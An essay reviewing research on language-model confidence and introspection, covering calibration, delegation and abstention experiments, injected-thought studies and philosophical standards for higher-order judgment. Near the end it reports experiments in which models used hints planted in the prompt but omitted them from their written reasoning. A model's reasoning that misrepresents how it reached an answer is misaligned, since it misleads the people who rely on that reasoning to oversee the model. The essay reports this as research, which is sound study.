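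In arithmetic, the same model's predictions matched its accuracy almost perfectly (0.99), but the test problems closely resembled the ones in training. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency instead. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

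A probe halfway through the network also tracked consistency, but it tracked accuracy only weakly. This suggests that the link between the models' confidence and consistency doesn't come only from their final output, which determines the probabilities of the options.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use both how settled their own answer is and how well they do on particular topics. An observer could also learn the latter from the models' record. This is similar to Hampton's distinction between private and public routes to a judgment, although an observer could estimate how settled an answer is by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

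The models were fairly small and answered without writing out any reasoning. The experiment shows what they could learn to use, but not what their verbal confidence was based on before the training.

### Being confidently wrong

In Koriat's experiments, recalling wrong letters also raised people's ratings, so the ratings were accurate only because most of the letters people recalled were right. Similarly, consistency predicts accuracy well only if most of the answers a model gives consistently are right, so Yax and colleagues expect it to be a better guide for more competent models. On a topic where many of those answers are wrong, a model that relies on consistency will be misled, much as the woman is when she half-remembers Bamako.

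The cues differ, though. Koriat's students relied on how much came to mind and how easily, whereas consistency depends on how much more probable one answer is than the others. On Koriat's account, half-remembering three possible capitals could strengthen someone's feeling of knowing, because a lot comes to mind. But a model that divided its probability equally among three of four options would have a consistency of only 0.21.

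Yax and colleagues point to a closer human parallel. In a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, people's confidence in what they had perceived was more closely related to how likely they were to give the same answer again than to how accurate they were.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, took their idea from Koriat. They asked seven models whether they could answer factual questions correctly, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". After they taught the models new facts, accuracy rose in every model, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but in six of the seven, the yes-or-no judgments became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most accuracy, yet the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, which is close to chance.

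If the models had been reading their stored facts directly, their judgments should have kept up with what they learned. Koriat made a similar argument using students who underestimated how much another round of study would help them. The argument is weaker for models, because training a model on one task can disrupt its performance on others, possibly including answering yes-or-no questions about itself.

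Fu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B work through mathematics problems, and checked at various points whether it judged that it could solve them. Its judgments moved closer to a firm "yes" or "no" as it wrote more. Further reasoning could raise or lower the model's confidence, whereas additional letters had generally raised the ratings of Koriat's students. The researchers measured how well the earlier judgments predicted the final one, not whether the judgments were correct, so this growing certainty may have been unjustified.

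Effort is another cue that people use. Koriat and Ackerman's students expected to forget the word pairs that had taken them longer to study. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their effort, ability and confidence, among other things. For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort ratings were the most informative for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were better for recall tasks.

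A student can notice how long she spends studying as she learns, but it isn't clear what a model's effort rating measures. The researchers left "effort" undefined and took no position on how the models produced their ratings. A high rating might reflect something about the model's own processing, or only that people usually describe such tasks as hard.

### Passing questions to a teammate

Ackerman adapted the experiments in which animals decline a difficult test, rather than asking models how confident they were. Models are trained on a great deal of what people write about their own minds, so they could imitate it convincingly without monitoring anything. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has been shown. Its goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible.

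Ackerman checked whether the models passed on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. Many did so to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for features such as the question's subject and length. But the correlation between passing and earlier errors was never higher than 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Passing correlated more strongly, at almost 0.5 in the best model, with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options. The models therefore made some use of their own uncertainty, but they chose badly when to pass partly because this uncertainty was a poor guide to their mistakes.

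The models also relied on misleading cues. Ackerman looked at which features of a question made models more likely to hand it off. Nearly 30% of the features with a significant effect were associated with *better* performance. For example, several models handed off questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them.

Some models also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the other features, this estimate often predicted the models' choices at least as well as their own uncertainty did. A model that passes on a question because few people would know the answer is doing the same thing as the woman if her 70% reflects how famous the capital is.

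Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. The others may have failed for reasons besides poor self-monitoring. OpenAI's models tended not to pass questions on, whatever their uncertainty. When models did answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so their uncertainty may have changed too.

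In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it. Some models changed their answers more often than when Ackerman told them only that their response had been lost, but the best achieved only about half the possible improvement. They were also less likely to change the answers they had been surest of, which should have been the easiest to predict.

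### Declining to answer

The models in the Delegate Game made only limited use of their uncertainty, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a stronger link between confidence and behavior. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned it to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers calculated its confidence in the first round from the probabilities it gave the options. This confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the difficulty, topic or wording of the question did.

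The researchers also steered Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they steered towards high confidence.

This shows that the pattern they used affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. To construct it, they compared questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly preferred answering. They may therefore have directly changed Gemma's willingness to answer. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts included the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable.

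In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It abstained more often as they raised the threshold, but it was far more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This is surprising because verbal confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

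In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) investigated this mismatch with eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it could either send its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In the four models that didn't write out their reasoning, the verbal ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. The AUROC for predicting the later decision was 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

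Such a gap could arise even if the ratings were only estimates of correctness. Suppose a model submits every answer it rates above 60%. Its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decisions but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

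In Gemma 4, steering with a pattern derived from the verbal ratings also changed the later decisions. This is better evidence than the earlier steering experiment, because the model gave those ratings before it was told it could abstain.

Readiness to commit is one possible explanation for the remainder, but a faulty estimate of correctness could also produce it if the model used the same estimate when it made its decision. People's confidence can be closely tied to their decisions too, as it was when Koriat and Goldsmith's students chose which answers to volunteer.

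Token probabilities did not explain 38% of the variation in Gemma's trivia ratings, and the earlier study treats this as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer. Kumaran's result also raises doubt about that interpretation. If the unexplained variation resembles that in Kumaran's experiments, it may reflect a tendency to stand by an answer more than a further check on whether the answer is right. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different kinds of questions.

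### Other formats and newer models

A model's confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several formats. In one, models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In another, they can answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring nothing for passing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points, so it should answer only if *p* is above two-thirds. The paper concludes that confidence varies with the format and is not a stable property of the model.

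Most of these experiments used small or older models, partly because steering and patching require access to a model's activations. The strongest models of late 2026 may rely on different cues. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tests some newer models, but it measures how well their confidence matches their accuracy, not what that confidence is based on. Most of the models in its June 2026 tests were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

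A model's average confidence could match its accuracy without the model evaluating any of its answers. If it classified 80% of the portraits correctly and gave a confidence of 80% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated. But the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of any June model. They could have achieved this by judging how hard each portrait was to classify, or by checking their own answers.

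## Whether a model's confidence judgment is a higher-order representation

Accurate confidence doesn't show what a model's confidence is about. A model that answers "Ouagadougou" and adds that it is 80% sure has said something about itself, but the process that produced the statement may have used only information about African capitals. Researchers who study whether models can introspect face the same difficulty and disagree about what a model would have to do to overcome it.

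### Three standards for introspection in models

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set the most lenient of the three standards in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report, and they don't require direct access to that state. Their definition fits accounts on which people understand themselves using the same theory of mind they apply to others.

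The paper's example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible next words. Google's Gemini can't read its own temperature. But a high setting makes its sentences stranger, so it can write a sentence about elephants and then estimate the setting from the result. If the estimate is correct, the temperature has caused an accurate report through the text.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly report his fever, which caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount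 of computation or less.

In one experiment, four models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at a range of temperatures. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentences, and they didn't beat chance at either task. These reports would fail the lenient standard too, because they weren't accurate.

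Singh and colleagues set the strictest standard. They require both privileged access and a second-order representation, meaning one that is about another of the model's states. They don't consider privileged access enough because everything a model does depends on its activations. For example, nobody calls it introspection when a model classifies a film review as positive, even though the model is reading out its own activations.

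Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had already asked for something similar. He imagines researchers stimulating the part of a model that makes it produce the word "love" while asking it what it is thinking about. The question could lead the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation could then make it add "love". The answer would be accurate, but the model would have registered nothing about its own state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that models register their own states before describing them.

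### Why the easier standard matters

Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations. They set aside the inferential view, which Carruthers holds, and call it "easier to satisfy".

If a person's judgment "I know this" can be higher-order even when they infer it from cues, a model doesn't have to inspect its activations to make a higher-order judgment either. So evidence that models can't inspect themselves wouldn't settle whether a model's judgment that it is "80% sure" is higher-order.

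The other two standards don't settle whether the judgment is higher-order either. A judgment can be mistaken, like the woman's when she half-remembers Bamako, or lack privileged access, like her friend's, and still be about knowledge. A model could likewise fail both Comșa and Shanahan's standard and Song's and still represent itself as knowing something.

The standard may be easy to satisfy, but that doesn't show that any model has satisfied it. Carruthers's theory requires the judgment to come from a capacity for attributing knowledge, and a confidence percentage that happens to be accurate is no evidence that it came from one.

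### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, a model predicts labels that researchers calculated from its own activations.

Ji-An and colleagues used descriptions of everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a baby that you hate her. They calculated a score for each description from Llama's activations and sorted the descriptions into two groups by score. They then gave Llama some descriptions with their group labels and had it label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance.

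However, the score was designed to track moral wrongness, so Llama could have done this by judging the actions described. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before deriving the score. The new score still came from Llama's activations but no longer corresponded to anything in the descriptions, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always choosing the more common label.

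This control may be too strict, since people may know that they are in doubt even though they can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons. A second re-examination avoids that problem because it concerns beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told models falsehoods and then asked about them. For example, they told a model that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, then asked who makes it. They measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in the model's activations, sorted each measurement into three levels, and had the model predict the levels.

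Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do the same. It received only the model's initial encodings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", before any further processing.

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

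The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which learned from half of the 900 examples while the models saw 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to do the task, but not that the models relied on the names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses how common the names are. If so, a model could appear to be reporting the strength of its beliefs when it was judging how famous something is, as the woman may do with Burkina Faso.

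### Detecting an injected thought

The results of the second kind of experiment are harder to explain by the input. Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and on some trials he added the pattern for a concept such as bread. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported the injection before the pattern had affected any of its visible text, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

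Singh and colleagues accept that this requires privileged access. But a model could pass the test by detecting that something is unusual, without representing any change to its activations. They therefore added trials in which they didn't change the activations and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi.

When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B answered "injection" on 10.9% of the real injection trials, 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt, and none of the ordinary trials. Neither option accurately describes a thought that someone has planted through the prompt, so this result is less damaging than it looks.

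The test with three options is fairer. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the activations | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Neither | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to a change in its activations. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, its answer "injection" would still be right 58% of the time (40.2 / (40.2 + 17.3 + 11.7)), compared with 33% for guessing, but "prompt manipulation" would be right only 32% of the time. The researchers had selected the injection settings at which each model did best.

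As Singh and colleagues point out, confusion about the source of a thought doesn't rule out awareness of the thought. Someone with a tune in her head may know that she is imagining it but not know whether she heard it on the radio that morning. Correctly identifying the source wouldn't prove that a model is aware of the thought either, since the model could learn to recognize the typical effects of an injection.

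In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked whether models that detect an injection know what was injected. They tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

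When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses also came earlier in its answers than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then make up what it was, much as people invent reasons for their behavior.

Some of the detections may come from a tendency to answer yes. At one setting, injections also led Qwen to claim in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect at the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model.

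*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some of the model's internal features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No" by default. Very many other features, which respond to different kinds of injection, together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their usual values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When made to guess, the model still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%, so detecting and naming depend largely on different mechanisms.

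Macar and colleagues show that this mechanism is more complicated than a single direction in the activations that makes the model say yes. But many of the gates are active when the model answers no to all sorts of questions. Tracing the circuit has not shown whether the mechanism represents that the model's processing has been disturbed, or whether a disturbance simply releases the answer "Yes".

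### What injections can reveal about confidence

Researchers impose an injected thought on a model, whereas confidence in an answer arises during ordinary processing. The injection experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on internal states that aren't evident in its text, but not that its statements of confidence do.

They do offer a parallel to the feeling of knowing. The woman senses that the name is close without being able to produce it, and Qwen can detect a concept without being able to name it. In both cases a signal may be available without its content. Macar and colleagues also found that the difference between the concepts Gemma usually detects and those it usually misses is associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. They suggest that this difference captures something like confidence. However,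 it concerns which injections Gemma detects, and they did not test whether it also affects how Gemma rates its answers.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) provides a more direct link. Ferrara changed the activations of eight open models, all smaller than those Lederman and Mahowald used, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in the two models Ferrara examined this way, a simple classifier could detect the change from the activations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%.

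One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident when Ferrara had intervened. Its confidence separated trials with an intervention from those without one with an AUROC of 0.647. A confidence rating can therefore carry information about a model's internal condition that its explicit answer doesn't. But the model need not represent that condition. A tired student may give lower ratings because she is finding everything harder, without noticing that she is tired.

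### Where the words "I know" come from

When a person says she is 70% sure that she knows the capital, her use of the word "know" is some evidence that she is thinking about her knowledge. The word is weaker evidence when a model uses it, because the model learned the word from human text and could produce a suitable sentence about its knowledge whether or not it represents that knowledge.

For example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and to explain how it had done so. The explanation included brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of reading anything aloud, and its explanation resembled what a human poet might say.

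A model's denials are no more reliable. When Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They think training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. So a model's statement that it is only a program and has no beliefs may also be a learned phrase.

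Learning the words from people doesn't rule out a connection with the model's own states. Children learn the word "know" from other people too. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, Gemma before its later training reported injections about as often when there were none (42.3%) as when there were. Another model they tested, OLMo, detected injections reliably only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The models had the words before those words became connected to the internal event. Something similar could happen with confidence, and researchers would have to examine what the confidence number depends on and how the model uses it.

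### A confidence read from the question

Suppose the model's 80% confidence comes entirely from the question. It has learned that models and people usually get national capitals right, and somewhat less often when the country is small. An outsider who knew this could make the same estimate from the question alone.

Much of what predicts a model's accuracy is public in this way. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. It found no advantage for self-prediction, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

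Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide private information because models tend to get the same questions right. The correctness of their three models' answers matched on about 80% of factual questions. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would be correct, using either its own activations or another model's as each processed the question. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, classifiers using the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts but no consistent advantage for mathematics. This is evidence that something specific to the model's memory is present before it answers. But the classifiers extracted this information, and the models may not use it when they state their confidence.

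*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence, rated from 1 to 5, with whether they had known the fact. Among obscure facts, where the subject's fame no longer helped to predict the models' choices, the correlation was 0.134, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In these models, stated confidence seems to contain only a little information beyond fame.

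A confidence judgment based on the question is easiest to explain as first-order. But public evidence can also support a conclusion about oneself, as when a psychologist infers that he could answer a six-year-old's question. Similarly, a model might infer that it knows a country's capital from the fact that it learned from encyclopedias, which list capitals. To show that a model does this, we would need to find that its estimate of whether it knows an answer differs appropriately from its estimate of whether a system that learned from something else does.

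### A confidence read from internal signals

The stored signal that influenced Gemma's later rating of an answer is a better candidate for a judgment about the model. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such ratings from the confidence implied by a model's scores for the possible answers. Those scores behave like the evidence behind the choice, while the stated rating may involve a further evaluation. But that evaluation could still be about the city, as it could in Fleming and Daw's second-order model.

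One way to investigate this is to keep the answer the same and change whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for answers in their own turn than for answers in the user's. The difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

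The ratings depended partly on whose answer it appeared to be, which shouldn't matter if a rating is only about whether the answer is right. But any reader could see from the conversation whose answer it appeared to be, and the researchers had supplied all four possible answers in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The models may have learned that text in their own turns tends to be right. The effect made their confidence less accurate, and it doesn't suggest that they checked whether they knew the answer.

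Lindsey found something closer to a check. When he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations, and "I meant to say that" is a claim about an earlier state. A model that used a similar check to distinguish answers it had retrieved from answers it had guessed would be a stronger candidate for a higher-order knowledge judgment than one that gives a high rating to every answer in its own turn.

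### A confidence read from written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might consider Bobo-Dioulasso, reject it, settle on Ouagadougou, and then report 80% confidence because the written reasoning contains only one rejected answer.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. When it answered without reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.851. They then gave the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured how uncertain it was about the answer DeepSeek would give. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841.

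The outside reader had the same text and did almost as well, so DeepSeek's confidence offered little or no advantage of the kind Song and colleagues require. Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no hidden sense of uncertainty to draw on, but their results don't quite establish this. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.57, so DeepSeek's number could also depend on something else, and Ferrara's models had information in their activations that did not appear in their answers.

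The judgment can still be higher-order without privileged access. A reader who sees the model waver can conclude that *the writer isn't sure*, which is a conclusion about the writer. If the model draws the same conclusion from the same text, it has a higher-order judgment about itself. On Carruthers's theory, people do much the same when they interpret their inner speech, except that nobody else can hear it.

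The text doesn't force that interpretation either. The model could treat the two cities as rival candidates, weigh the reasons for each and arrive at 80% without attributing doubt to anyone. Written reasoning can also misrepresent the process that produced an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but usually left them out of their written reasoning. A model that judged its knowledge by rereading such reasoning would conclude that it had worked out an answer it had actually taken from a hint.

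### Five verdicts on "80% sure"

Suppose a model answers "Ouagadougou" and says it is 80% sure, basing that confidence partly on internal signals. Existing views about human knowledge judgments imply different answers to whether the model's confidence judgment is a higher-order representation.

| View | Verdict on the model's judgment | Finding that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Not self-knowledge, because the model relies on cues | The judgment follows what the model has stored, even when every known cue points the other way |
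| Cue-utilization | A judgment about its own knowledge, if it uses the cues to estimate what it knows | The number changes with the difficulty of the test but not with evidence about what the model has learned |
| First-order heuristic | An estimate that the answer is right | The model separates "this is right" from "I knew this", and acts on the difference |
| Interpretive theory | Higher-order if the model's capacity for attributing knowledge produced it | Disabling that capacity leaves the confidence judgment intact |
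| Procedural metacognition | At most an evaluation of its own processing, without a thought about knowing | The signal reflects only the question, or has no effect on what the model does next |

The verdict from direct access is the least useful here, because it concerns only how the model reached its judgment.

A model's confidence judgment qualifies most easily as a higher-order representation on Koriat's approach, but it would not be one if the model were only predicting its score. In that case, its confidence rating on questions about West Africa might rise when a test offers two options instead of four, but stay the same when the model is told that its developers removed all texts about the region from its training data.

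A first-order account fits most of the evidence about models so far, since an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right could produce accurate confidence ratings and sensible decisions to abstain. To challenge it, researchers would need cases where a model gives a correct answer that it didn't know. Suppose a model answers that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and a user confirms it. The model should now be almost certain of the answer, but if it had been guessing, it should still judge that it hadn't known. Saying "I was guessing" would be weak evidence of that judgment, because the phrase is common in human text. It would be stronger evidence if the model chose to look up the capitals of neighboring countries more often after confirmed guesses than after confirmed answers that it had reliably retrieved.

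Proust requires conscious feelings, and the experiments on confidence don't show that a model feels anything, so her verdict on models is uncertain. Without that requirement, the signal in Gemma is a reasonable candidate, since steering experiments suggest that confidence affects whether the model abstains. Shea could count the signal as higher-order if its function were to indicate how reliable the model's processing is.

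Carruthers's theory suggests the most practical experiment, which is similar to the one in which Nicholson and colleagues kept people busy interpreting voices. Researchers could find and disable the components that a model uses to work out what a character in a story knows. If the model could still answer questions about Africa and abstain sensibly, but its statements about what it knows became unreliable, those statements would probably depend on the capacity it uses to attribute knowledge to others. If the statements were unaffected, the 80% would more likely be an estimate about the answer, which the model had learned to express in the first person.
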